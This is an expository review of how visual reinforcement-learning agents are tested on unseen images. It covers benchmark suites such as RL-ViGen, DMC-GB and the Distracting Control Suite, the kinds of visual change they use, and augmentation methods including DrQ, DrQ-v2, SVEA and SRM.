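# Out-of-distribution generalisation in visual reinforcement learning: what benchmarks limited to isolated tasks fail to show

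## How agents that learn from images are trained and tested on unseen images

In visual reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions from images, with a numerical reward as its only feedback on success. Researchers apply it to video games and to simulated robots and cars. Such agents often fail when the images change, even if the task stays the same. For *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained agents to run and jump through a two-dimensional platform game against a black background. At their best point in training, the agents completed the course in 90% of episodes on average. When the researchers made the background purple but kept the course, controls and scoring the same, the success rate fell to 7% and the average distance covered fell from 453 units to 183. An agent must cover 490 units to succeed.

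A player that presses right and jump at every step, whatever is on the screen, finishes the course in 59% of episodes, more often than the agents did with the purple background, although it incurs heavy penalties for jumping. This means the purple background led the agents to choose wrong actions, rather than merely depriving them of useful information.

Researchers have proposed many remedies for this kind of failure and rank them by testing agents on images that were absent from training, but the value of these rankings is disputed. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argued that existing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks and tests) gave a distorted picture of progress because they covered isolated tasks and few kinds of change. It compared algorithms across five families of tasks and found that none came out best in all of them. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) offers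 some evidence the other way, reporting that a single method had the highest aggregate scores in two of those families. If rankings carry over between families, a small test on a few simulated walkers is a reasonable guide to choosing a method for a robot arm, but otherwise much of the published ranking applies only to the walkers.

### From pixels to actions

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field's foundations by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the general problem as learning behaviour through trial and error in a changing environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which contains everything that affects what happens next. In the platform game, the state is the position and speed of the figure and the layout of the ground. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In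 the platform game, the agent gains reward for covering new ground and loses a little for jumping, for standing still and for time spent. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is the rule that maps the agent's input to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

In visual reinforcement learning, the agent receives an image instead of the state. A part of the environment called the renderer draws the image from the state, and the image may leave out information. For example, a still picture of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its speed. *V-Simba* (2026), a paper on network design for such agents, therefore treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action,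 and "partially observable" means that the agent acts on observations that may not determine the state.

DrQ-v2 is an example of an algorithm that learns from images. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and later comparisons use it as a baseline. Its input is a stack of the last three frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, from which the networks can infer speeds. An encoder compresses the stack into a short vector. An actor turns that vector into an action, and a critic estimates the future return from the vector and an action.

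During training the agent acts, with random noise added to its actions so that it tries new things, and the program stores each experience (images, action, reward, next images) in a large memory called the replay buffer. At every step it also draws a random batch of 256 stored experiences and shifts the images by up to four pixels in a random direction. The critic then learns to match the target

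y = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γ^n min(Q₁, Q₂)

Here the r terms are the rewards of the next n steps, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimates of two separate critics for the situation n steps ahead. Taking the lower of the two reduces overestimation. The actor learns to choose actions with high estimates from the critics.

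One detail matters for everything that follows. Only the critics' error adjusts the encoder; the actor's training signal does not touch it. *Squint* (2026), a fast training method for robots, has the same arrangement. The encoder therefore keeps whatever in the training images helps to predict reward. If the background was black in every one of those images, the training objective cannot separate an encoder that ignores the background from one whose output becomes useless on purple. At test time the critics and the replay buffer play no part, and the agent acts through its encoder and actor alone. (The agents in the platform game used PPO, an older actor-critic algorithm that learns from fresh experience instead of a replay buffer, and they received one frame at a time.)

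Five simulators supply most of the tasks in this literature:

- DeepMind Control has simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a humanoid, that must balance, reach, walk or run; an episode lasts 1,000 steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, so the return cannot exceed 1,000.
- Robosuite has robot arms at a table, with tasks such as opening a door or lifting an object.
- Adroit has a many-jointed robot hand that must handle a door, a hammer or a pen, with rewards that come rarely.
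- CARLA is a realistic driving simulator with adjustable weather, light and roads.
- Habitat places the agent inside three-dimensional scans of buildings, where it navigates from a first-person view.

### Problems that differ only in the picture

Cherepanov and colleagues give the setting a compact formal statement. Let ξ stand for a complete description of how the environment draws its images: background, colours, light and so on. Each ξ defines one decision problem,

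M_ξ = (S, A, P, r, Ω, O_ξ, ρ₀, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state after an action, r the reward, and ρ₀ the probabilities of the starting states. Ω is the set of possible images. The observation kernel O_ξ(·|s) represents the renderer and gives the probability of each image when the environment is in state s. Only O depends on ξ, so all the problems in the family share the dynamics P and the reward r.

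The expected return of a policy π in one of these problems, over an episode of T steps, is

J(π; M_ξ) = E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Published scores are often plain sums without the discount, as with the limit of 1,000 in DeepMind Control. A test rarely uses a single renderer, so one also needs a probability distribution D over values of ξ, and J(π; D) is the average of J(π; M_ξ) over renderers drawn from D. With one distribution for training and another for testing, the generalisation gap is

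Δ(π) = J(π; D_train) − J(π; D_test)

Researchers usually measure generalisation zero-shot, with no further training or adaptation once the test begins. In the protocol of Yuan and colleagues, the agent trains in one fixed scene and is then tested in a range of unseen ones. The strict definition in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) allows the learner no data from the test conditions.

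By that standard, the figures from the platform game are generous. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents from different random seeds, tested each one at intervals on both backgrounds, and averaged the highest values the agents ever reached on each measure. An engineer without purple images could not have known when to stop training. The 90% and the 7% may also come from different moments in the same run, and so from different policies, whereas Δ(π) refers to a single policy. The researchers used the maxima on purpose, to find out how far a method could close the gap at best, which makes the 7% on the purple background an even worse result. They also report the drop in success as a share of the training score, so a fall of 83 percentage points becomes a gap of 92%. Anyone who compares gaps across papers has to check whether they are given in percentage points or as a share of the training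 score.

The gap has more serious faults as a measure. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will have a gap of about zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. The test conditions may also be easier or harder than the training conditions for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Suppose one algorithm scores 900 in training and 600 in the test, and another scores 500 and 450. The second has the smaller gap but performs worse in the test. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure. They would keep the gap as a supplement, to separate algorithms with similar test scores or to inform users for whom an unexpected drop in performance is worse than a low average.

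### New samples and new distributions

Unseen images can come from the same distribution as the training images or from a different one, and the two cases call for different expectations. The usual example of in-distribution testing is Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from numerical seeds. In the standard protocol, the agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels, and researchers then test it on new levels drawn from the same generator's full distribution. If the agent does worse on the test levels than on the training levels, it has fitted itself to those 200, and training on more levels would be the natural remedy.

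Out-of-distribution testing uses conditions that the training distribution does not produce. If D_train contains only a black background, a purple background is out of distribution, however long the agent trains. This depends on the training set-up. If the designers had drawn the training backgrounds at random from the whole colour wheel, purple would have been in distribution. Several remedies for visual failure widen D_train in roughly this way.

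Kirk and colleagues use a broader framework, the contextual Markov decision process, in which a "context" fixed for each episode can alter the dynamics, the reward and the starting state as well as the image. Visual generalisation, as Cherepanov and colleagues use the term, is the case where the context alters only the image. In the broader framework, it is easy to construct families of problems in which success under new contexts is impossible without prior knowledge of them, so every method that generalises must assume that something will stay the same. Kirk and colleagues infer that an improvement in some settings could do harm in others, by analogy with the "no free lunch" theorems on the limits of general-purpose learning. If they are right, there is reason to doubt, even before any experiment, that one ranking of algorithms holds for all visual changes. The dispute over benchmarks depends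 on how often rankings reverse on the tasks that people care about, which this argument does not establish.

### A new renderer as a new policy

A policy over pixels, π(a|o), gives action probabilities for each image o. What happens in the game depends on what the agent does in each state. To get from one to the other, average the policy over all the images that the renderer might draw for that state:

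π_ξ(a|s) = ∫ π(a|o) O_ξ(do|s)

Cherepanov and colleagues call π_ξ the induced state policy. When the number of possible images is finite, the integral is a sum of the action probabilities for each image, weighted by how often the renderer produces that image.

Their theorem concerns the problem M, in which the agent reads the state directly instead of seeing images. Running the pixel policy π in M_ξ produces each sequence of states and actions with the same probability as running π_ξ in M, so J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M).

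Given a state s, the renderer draws an image from O_ξ and the policy picks an action a from that image alone, so the probability of a given s is the average above, π_ξ(a|s). The next state depends only on the current state and action, through P, which is the same for every ξ. Both processes start from the same ρ₀ and follow the same rule at every step, so any sequence of states and actions has the same probability in both. Their expected returns are therefore equal, as is any other measure that depends only on states and actions, such as distance covered or success rate.

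As an example with invented numbers, suppose the character in a platform game faces either flat ground or a hole, each with probability ½. It can run or jump. Running on flat ground or jumping at a hole earns a reward of 1, the other choice earns 0, and the episode then ends. The renderer can draw only two pictures, A and B. After training, the policy jumps with probability 0.05 when it receives picture A and 0.95 when it receives picture B.

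| Background | State | Chance of picture A | Chance of picture B | Resulting chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Flat ground | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14 |
| Black | Hole | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 |
| Purple | Flat ground | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23 |
| Purple | Hole | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32 |

The last column is the induced state policy. The expected reward is ½ × 0.86 + ½ × 0.86 = 0.86 on black and ½ × 0.77 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.545 on purple, so the generalisation gap is 0.315. The pixel policy is the same in both cases. An agent with direct access to the state would also earn 0.545 if it jumped with probability 0.23 on flat ground and 0.32 at a hole, so changing the renderer had the same effect as replacing one policy with another in a fixed problem.

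How much performance drops depends on the task. Suppose an agent on a longer course must clear three holes in a row to succeed, sees a new image at each hole, and isn't penalised for needless jumps. Its success rate is 0.86³, or 64%, on black and 0.32³, or 3%, on purple. If half the episodes are black and half purple, the overall rate is the average, about 33%. Averaging the jump probabilities first, to 0.59, and then cubing would wrongly give 21%. This is why J(π; D) averages returns, rather than policies, over renderers.

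The theorem implies that when two test conditions share P and r, any difference in performance between them comes from a difference between two induced policies in the same problem. It does not predict how large that difference will be.

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, model a visual change as a function f applied to the image s before it reaches the encoder φ, so that the agent acts on φ(f(s)) instead of φ(s). They derive upper bounds on the generalisation gap and conclude that the most important factor is the distance between the encoder's outputs with and without the change. Their experiments with changed colours and backgrounds in DeepMind Control agree with this. If the two outputs are identical, the actor behaves in the same way. Two quite different outputs may also lead the actor to the same action,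 so the distance can overstate the problem where a comparison of the induced policies would not. The function f cannot represent some changes of camera angle, because two states may look identical from the training camera but different from the new one. A renderer that draws directly from the state, as O_ξ does, can represent them.

The theorem of Cherepanov and colleagues assumes that the policy responds only to the current image. Their own agent satisfies this assumption because it sees a single frame, but DrQ-v2 chooses each action from three frames. Its action therefore depends on where the body was one and two steps ago, which a table of action probabilities for each current state cannot describe. If the renderer always draws the same image for the same state, the argument can be repaired by treating the last three states as one larger state. This repair fails when the images are random,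 because the same frame influences several successive actions and makes them dependent on one another. Kirk and colleagues define the zero-shot problem for policies that may use the whole history of an episode, so an agent that starts badly on purple and adjusts within the episode still counts as generalising zero-shot. Even for agents with memory, a difference in performance between the two conditions can be attributed to the images, since nothing else differs. This no longer holds for any agent if a test also alters P or r, as some of the changes in RL-ViGen do.

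## The kinds of visual change used in tests

Every test of visual generalisation changes something in ξ, the description of how the simulator draws its images. Most tests in DeepMind Control and similar simulators change colours, backgrounds, lights or cameras. Some tests in RL-ViGen also change the layout of a road or the build of a robot, which gives the agent a new control problem along with new images. Researchers usually group their settings into levels called "easy", "hard" and so on, but these names have no common scale, so a reader has to look at the actual settings.

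*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added random colours, video backgrounds and camera positions to DeepMind Control without changing the physics of the tasks. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the size of most of these changes. In static mode, the colours, background and camera change only between episodes, while in dynamic mode they also change smoothly during an episode. Park and colleagues based their protocol on RL-ViGen. In DeepMind Control, they tested seven kinds of change one at a time, each at an easy and a hard level.

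### Colours and backgrounds

A computer stores a colour as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. For each of these numbers, x, the Distracting Control Suite draws a new value uniformly between x − β and x + β at the start of an episode, and it does this for every body in the scene. With β = 0.1, a value of 0.5 becomes something between 0.4 and 0.6. In dynamic mode the colour then drifts at every step,

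x_n = x_{n−1} + N(0, 0.03β)

where N(0, 0.03β) is a small random number from a normal distribution centred on zero. The drift never takes the colour further than β from the original.

Park and colleagues treat the colour of the agent's body and the colour of the background (the sky or the grid on the ground) as separate changes. This lets them see whether an agent copes with one but not the other, which they could not learn from a test that recolours everything at once.

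A large colour change isn't necessarily difficult. Yuan and colleagues included simulated four-legged Unitree robots in their tests, and at the hard level the robot's colour closely resembles its surroundings. An agent that had no trouble with unfamiliar colours could still fail here because the robot's outline is hard to make out.

Video backgrounds replace the scenery with natural footage. Stone and colleagues project clips from the public DAVIS 2017 collection onto the skybox, the distant surface that surrounds the simulated scene. At the start of each episode, the suite picks a clip and a frame at random. In static mode it holds that frame. In dynamic mode it plays the clip forwards or backwards, reversing at either end so that the motion has no cuts.

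The floor would hide much of the footage, so the researchers made it fully transparent in a task where an arm reaches for a target, and mostly transparent in several others. They kept it solid for the cheetah and walker bodies because the ground is relevant to their running and walking tasks. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, by Hansen and Wang (2020), introduced a benchmark called DMC-GB, in which the easy video test replaces only the sky and the hard one replaces the whole background, including the floor. Park and colleagues use the same division. In the hard test, the image no longer shows the ground under the walker, although the physics simulation still includes it. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from missing information rather than distraction.

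Stone and colleagues usually set the background's difficulty by the number of clips, from 0 to 60. This makes sense for an agent that trains with the clips and must cope with all of them. For an agent trained on the plain background, every clip is new, so a larger collection does not make any one episode harder. To test such agents, the researchers kept all 60 clips and blended them with the original sky, weighting the footage by β and the sky by 1 − β.

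### Light

Three of the seven changes in Park and colleagues' protocol alter a light that follows the agent. One gives the light a random colour, and another moves it to a new position at the same distance. The horizontal angle of that position comes from a normal distribution with a mean of π/6 (30°) at the easy level and π/3 (60°) at the hard level. The standard deviation is 1 radian (about 57°) at both levels, and the distribution of the vertical angle does not change between them.

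The spread is so wide that the easy and hard distributions of the light's horizontal angle overlap by about four-fifths. Most light positions at the hard level could just as well have occurred at the easy one, so an agent scoring about the same on both is weak evidence of how it copes with more extreme lighting.

The third change starts the light at a random position and moves it around the agent by π/200 per step at the easy level and π/100 at the hard level. A full circle takes 400 steps at the easy level and 200 at the hard level, so the light goes round more than once in an episode of 1,000 steps, and the shading on the body changes throughout.

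A moving light slightly complicates the formal account, because the image depends on the light's angle as well as the body's state. A playing video or a drifting camera complicates it in the same way. One can treat the angle as an extra part of the state. It affects neither the reward nor the body's motion, so any difference in return between two lighting conditions still comes from the images.

In the driving simulator CARLA, light changes together with the weather. Each of RL-ViGen's three driving levels has two weather conditions, which vary the rain, the wetness of the road and the light. The medium level, for example, has light and heavy rain at sunset, and the hard level has two kinds of low light. If a wet road also gave the tyres less grip, the test would change the dynamics as well as the picture. Whether wetness affects grip depends on how the simulator models the road, which the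 images alone don't show.

### Camera

Park and colleagues shift the camera by a random offset along each of the three axes. Each offset is uniform between −0.08 and 0.08 at the easy level and between −0.15 and 0.15 at the hard level, in the simulator's units of length. The shift slightly changes where the body appears in the image.

The camera in the Distracting Control Suite can move much further. It can travel over part of a hemisphere in front of the agent, move closer or further away, and roll, which tilts the horizon. The two position angles and the roll angle are each at most πβ/2, and the distance ranges from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original.

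| β | Largest camera angle | Camera distance (original = 1) | Largest change in a colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9° | 0.95 to 1.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 18° | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1 |

The suite also has a benchmark that combines all three kinds of change. Its easy level uses the settings in the first row with four video clips, and its medium level uses the camera and colour settings in the second row. The camera always points at the agent or, in tasks with a fixed camera, at the agent's starting position. In dynamic mode, the camera's speed varies at random within limits that also grow with β. At β = 0.1, the roll can change by at most 0.36° per step.

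RL-ViGen also lets researchers change the field of view, the angle that the camera takes in. A wider field of view makes everything in the picture smaller. Yuan and colleagues ran their camera tests on the tasks with a robot hand, and at the hard level they made large changes to the camera's position, direction and field of view at the same time.

### Distractors and filters

A moving distractor is an object that moves through the picture without affecting the task. Video backgrounds add many of these at once. Other cars in CARLA aren't distractors, because the agent has to avoid hitting them.

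An image filter alters the rendered image, such as by blurring it or adding noise, and needs no access to the simulated scene. Researchers often apply filters to training images. For example, Hansen and Wang's random overlay mixes each image o with an unrelated photograph ε to give (1 − α)o + αε, with α = 0.5 in their experiments. Filters are less common as tests. DMC-GB, its successor DMC-GB2, the Distracting Control Suite and RL-ViGen have no separate category for moving distractors, blur or noise. The closest are two low-light driving conditions in RL-ViGen with "noisy" in their names.

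### Photometric and geometric change

*A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) divides changes to images into photometric and geometric types. Photometric changes, such as recolouring the walker, alter only colour and light. Geometric changes, such as tilting the picture, alter only the spatial arrangement of the pixels.

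The distinction matters because an agent that controls a body has to know where things are. If the walker turns from yellow to blue, its foot still occupies the same pixels. But if the camera rolls by 9°, the most that the Distracting Control Suite allows at β = 0.1, a point 40 pixels from the centre of an 84 by 84 pixel image moves by about six pixels. DrQ-v2 trains on images shifted by up to four pixels, so this roll can move the foot further than those shifts do. The roll also changes the apparent slope of the ground, which a shift does not.

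Almuzairee and colleagues argue that the usual image encoders can learn to give the same output when a picture is recoloured (a photometric change) but not when it is rotated or shifted (a geometric change). If so, success on photometric tests is weak evidence of success on geometric ones.

Some changes used in tests fit the division only roughly. Almuzairee and colleagues count video backgrounds as photometric, although a video replaces the background's content rather than just recolouring it. The classification works because the pixels of the agent's body stay in place. Moving a light also leaves the body in place, but it moves any shadows.

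A camera that moves around the body may show a leg that was hidden behind the other one, which no rearrangement of the old picture's pixels could produce. A camera roll only rotates the picture, apart from what enters or leaves at the edges. This is why the theory of Lyu and colleagues can describe a roll but not every new viewpoint. An agent that passes a test with rotated pictures may therefore still fail when the camera moves to the side.

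### Changes that alter the control problem

All the changes so far, except possibly a wet road, leave the dynamics P and the reward r unchanged. One way to check this is to imagine an agent that reads the state directly and never sees an image. A purple background or a tilted camera would not affect its score. If a change could lower this agent's score, failure in the test is no longer purely visual.

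New road layouts fall into this second group. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on highways in CARLA and tested them on narrow roads, in tunnels and on roundabouts. An agent that has only driven on highways may never have learned to steer around a roundabout, even if it is given the exact position of every kerb. All the algorithms did badly in these tests, but their encoders may not be the reason.

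Uncertainty about the weather makes this result even harder to interpret. The RL-ViGen paper reports heavy rain at sunset for the layout tests in its main text, but its appendix lists the same weather as in training. If the main text is right and the agents trained in other weather, the road and the light changed at the same time.

Tests with a new robot body raise a similar problem. In Robosuite, Yuan and colleagues trained agents on the Panda robot arm and tested them on the KUKA IIWA and the Kinova3. Their controller takes each action as a change relative to the arm's current pose, so actions have the same number of dimensions and the same meaning on all three arms. The arms still differ in their joints, how they move and how they look, and the arm takes up a large part of the image. A poor score could come from the new appearance, the new mechanics or both. Drawing the KUKA on screen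 while simulating the Panda would isolate the effect of appearance.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in their third main conclusion that new scene structures and new bodies change the action space and the transition probabilities as well as the observations. Failures under these changes are still useful to anyone who wants to move a policy from one robot to another, but they are weak evidence about how well an algorithm withstands visual change.

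Object shape is less clearly a visual change, because a differently shaped object may also need a different grip. RL-ViGen offers different object shapes for the robot hand to handle.

### How the main suites choose their conditions

The table shows which kinds of change each suite offers. The last row covers the DeepMind Control tests of Park and colleagues, which are a protocol rather than a separate suite.

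| Suite | Tasks | Colour | Video background | Light | Camera or picture geometry | Layout | Agent's build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 16 games | Artwork varies by level | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Distracting Control Suite | 6 in DeepMind Control | Yes | Yes | No | Position, distance, roll | No | No |
| DMC-GB | 5 in DeepMind Control | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DMC-GB2 | 6 in DeepMind Control | Yes | Yes | No | Rotation, shift | No | No |
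| RL-ViGen | Five task families | Yes | Yes | Yes | Position, angle, field of view | Driving and navigation | All families except navigation |
| Park and colleagues | 6 in DeepMind Control | Body and background separately | Yes | Position, colour, movement | Position | No | No |

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games. In each game, the level generator sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when characters and objects appear. The training set of 200 levels mentioned earlier is for the easy version of the games. For the hard version, the default in the paper, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 levels.

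To measure how many levels an agent needs to generalise, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and tested them on levels outside those sets. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels themselves. This is unusual in machine learning, where larger training sets are usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum.

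A new Procgen level can have both new artwork and a new layout, so it is unclear from a low score whether the agent misread the picture or met a situation it had never learned to handle.

The suites built on DeepMind Control keep the task fixed and change only the picture. In a zero-shot experiment with their suite, Stone and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary images and tested them with each kind of change separately, at increasing values of β. In another experiment, they included the changes during training too, and held back 30 background clips from the test portion of DAVIS for testing. Testing on those clips resembles testing on new Procgen levels, since the agent has already trained with other clips from the same collection.

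DMC-GB trains agents in one fixed environment and tests them on four sets: easy and hard colours, and easy and hard videos. The colour tests change the background, the floor and the agent's body together. Hansen and Wang also tested a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube to a target, and for that task they varied the camera, lighting and textures as well.

Almuzairee and colleagues extended this benchmark to DMC-GB2 because they considered existing tests too heavily photometric. DMC-GB2 has six photometric test sets, which use new colours, video backgrounds or both, and six geometric ones, which use rotations, shifts or both. Each of these variations has an easy and a hard level.

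Whether the geometric sets are out of distribution depends on how the agent was trained. In their main comparison, Almuzairee and colleagues trained several methods on images with random rotations of up to 180° and shifts of up to 16 pixels, so those agents' training already included both kinds of change. Their baseline DrQ, the predecessor of DrQ-v2, trained with small shifts only, so the geometric tests were new to it.

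RL-ViGen sorts its changes into five categories: visual appearance, camera view, lighting, scene structure and the agent's body (which the paper calls "cross embodiments"). Appearance covers both colours and video backgrounds. This range is an advance on earlier suites, as Yuan and colleagues claim, although they say the Distracting Control Suite has two kinds of change when it has three.

The levels for robot arms in RL-ViGen are cumulative. The easy level changes the background. The next adds a moving light and a new colour for the arm, and the last adds a video background. Each level has ten scenes, and every agent gets ten attempts at each scene. The paper calls these levels easy, hard and extreme in one place and easy, medium and hard in another, so a "hard" score may or may not come from tests with a video background. When two things change at once between levels, a drop in score can't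 be traced to a single cause.

The suite allows more combinations of visual change and task family than its published comparison tested. Five categories of change and five task families make 25 pairs. Yuan and colleagues mark four of these as not applicable, such as a new scene structure for a walking robot, and their experiments cover 13 of the other 21. They tested appearance and lighting in all five families, usually together, but camera views only with the robot hand, road layouts only in driving and new bodies only with robot arms. For these last three categories, the comparison can't separate the effect of the visual change from the effect of the task family.

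## How algorithms are made to withstand visual change

All of these tests take place after training. Two policies that act alike on every training image earn the same training reward, even if one would jump at a hole on a purple background and the other would run into it. The reward also cannot distinguish an encoder that ignores a black background from one that fails on purple. A researcher who wants the policy that jumps has to build in a preference for it.

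Kirk and colleagues argue that every method that generalises must assume that something will stay the same. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, likewise call generalisation to unseen decision problems generally unfeasible without assumptions about how the problems are related. Even in a purely visual test, researchers have to guess which properties of the image will change. They build this guess into the agent by altering the training images, adding a loss (a quantity that training tries to reduce) or choosing a particular kind of encoder.

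### Policies that the training reward cannot separate

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained agents on 47 levels and rewarded horizontal progress. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the score and timer panel in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. The timer runs at the same rate in every attempt, so it roughly indicates how far the character has travelled. Agents that received only the panel as input still reached the target training reward of 5,000.

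When the researchers covered the panel with a black rectangle during training, the mean reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The unseen levels also had new layouts, so the panel was probably one of several causes of the low scores.

Song and colleagues model such cases by splitting the observation into two parts,

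o = h(f(s), g_ξ(s))

where f(s) is the part that looks the same under every renderer, g_ξ(s) is the part that depends on the renderer ξ, and h combines them. An agent can use either part to work out the state as long as ξ does not change.

Their simplest experiment replaces the image with a list of numbers. A fixed matrix W turns the state s into one part of the list, Ws, and a random matrix V_ξ, different for each level, turns it into the other part, V_ξ s. Neither matrix loses information (WᵀW and V_ξᵀV_ξ both equal the identity). The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the list to give an action. If Gs is the best action in state s, then for any number α the policy

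K_α = [ αGWᵀ , (1 − α)GV_ξᵀ ]

gives the action αGs + (1 − α)Gs = Gs on the training level. Infinitely many policies are therefore optimal there. On a new level with matrix V_ξ′, the same policy gives αGs + (1 − α)GV_ξᵀV_ξ′ s, which in general equals Gs only when α = 1.

Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent from a random starting point cannot remove the level-specific part of the policy, so a generalisation gap must remain. In experiments on the longer version, the gap shrank when they added linear layers or made the layers wider. Extra linear layers do not let the network represent new policies, but they change which of the equally good policies training finds.

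Choosing a network involves an assumption about what will generalise. Hansen and colleagues trained the DrQ algorithm on a walking task with two kinds of encoder. On recoloured images, it scored 569 with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and 94 with a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and learns how to combine them.

### Small shifts

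Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, introduced DrQ to reduce overfitting to limited experience. This is a narrower problem than visual generalisation, because the images looked the same in training and testing. They trained soft actor-critic, an existing algorithm, with each of five encoders, ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Performance fell as the encoders grew, because the larger ones were overfitting. When the images were randomly shifted, all five performed about equally well.

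To shift an 84 by 84 image, DrQ extends each edge by four pixels, repeating the pixels at the border, and cuts out an 84 by 84 window at random. The window has 81 possible positions. DrQ draws a new one every time it takes the image from the replay buffer. Underlying this is the assumption that

Q(o, a) = Q(aug(o, ν), a)

for every image o, action a and shift ν. Here Q is the return that the agent can expect after taking action a, and aug(o, ν) is the altered image. Kostrikov and colleagues call an alteration with this property optimality-invariant. It is a stricter condition than the one for image classification. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a driver who sees a mirrored bend has to steer the other way.

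DrQ uses the assumption twice. For a stored experience with reward r and next image o′, it averages the target over K shifts of the next image and the critic's error over M shifts of the current one:

y = r + γ (1/K) Σ_k Q̄(aug(o′, ν′_k), a′_k)

L_Q = (1/M) Σ_m [Q(aug(o, ν_m), a) − y]²

Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, and a′_k is the action the actor outputs for the k-th shifted copy of the next image. Averaging makes both estimates less noisy. The published version uses K = M = 2.

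DrQ-v2 uses one shift per image instead of several, and smooths the result by replacing each pixel with the average of its four nearest neighbours. Yarats and colleagues also replaced soft actor-critic with DDPG, whose actor outputs a single action rather than probabilities. This made it simple to add the n-step target described earlier. The actor minimises

L_π = −min(Q₁(z, a), Q₂(z, a)), with z = φ(aug(o)) and a = π(z) + ε

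where φ is the encoder and ε is random noise that shrinks as training goes on. These changes make learning faster, but the assumption about images is the same as in DrQ. Both algorithms train the agent on pictures that are a few pixels out of place and never on a new colour.

### Strong augmentation in the critic

One could also train DrQ on strongly altered images. Besides overlaying random photographs, a common choice is random convolution, which changes an image's colours and textures by passing it through a network layer with random weights. Hansen and colleagues found two problems with altering every image this way.

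Altering images causes two problems for the critic. First, its target becomes noisy. Suppose the slow critic values the next situation at 100 given the original image, but at 80 or 120 given different altered copies. The same stored experience then has a different target each time it comes up, and the critic trains on its own fluctuating errors. Second, altered images are harder to learn from. If the critic cannot fit them well, its errors on them dominate training, and its estimates for the original images get worse too.

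SVEA, the method that Hansen and colleagues propose, keeps the altered images out of the target:

y = r + γ max_{a′} Q̄(φ̄(o′), a′)

L_SVEA = α [Q(φ(o), a) − y]² + β [Q(φ(aug(o)), a) − y]²

SVEA trains the critic to give the original image and its altered copy the same value, which is calculated from the unaltered next image. "Unaltered" images still have DrQ's small shifts. The weights α and β are both ½ in most experiments. In actor-critic versions, the actor supplies the action a′ because the agent cannot search through all possible actions. The actor trains only on unaltered images and, as in DrQ-v2, does not update the encoder. Park and colleagues describe SVEA as mixing targets from altered and unaltered images, but the original method uses only targets from unaltered images.

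SVEA relies on the alterations being optimality-invariant and on the test images resembling the altered training images. Hansen and colleagues treat the visual change in a test as another alteration with unknown settings. A wide enough range of alterations in training will probably include those settings or similar ones.

Batra and Sukhatme (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, object that success is weak evidence of true extrapolation when the training augmentations resemble the test changes. Random convolution, for example, recolours the agent and the background, as do the colour tests. This is a fair criticism of claims that an agent can handle unforeseen changes, though it matters less to an engineer who knows that only the lighting and wall colours will vary. The training and test images also don't have to match. Random overlay, for example,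 covers the agent's body as well as the background, whereas a video background leaves the body unchanged.

SRM, short for spectrum random masking, alters images in another way. A Fourier transform F expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves represent broad areas of light and dark, and fast ones represent edges and fine texture. In outline, the method deletes a random selection of the waves and turns the rest back into an image:

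aug(o) = F⁻¹(m ⊙ F(o))

The mask m is 0 at each frequency to remove and 1 at each frequency to keep, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. SRM changes the training images rather than the learning rule, so other methods can use it as their aug(o). Park and colleagues use it this way in one variant of VIGOR.

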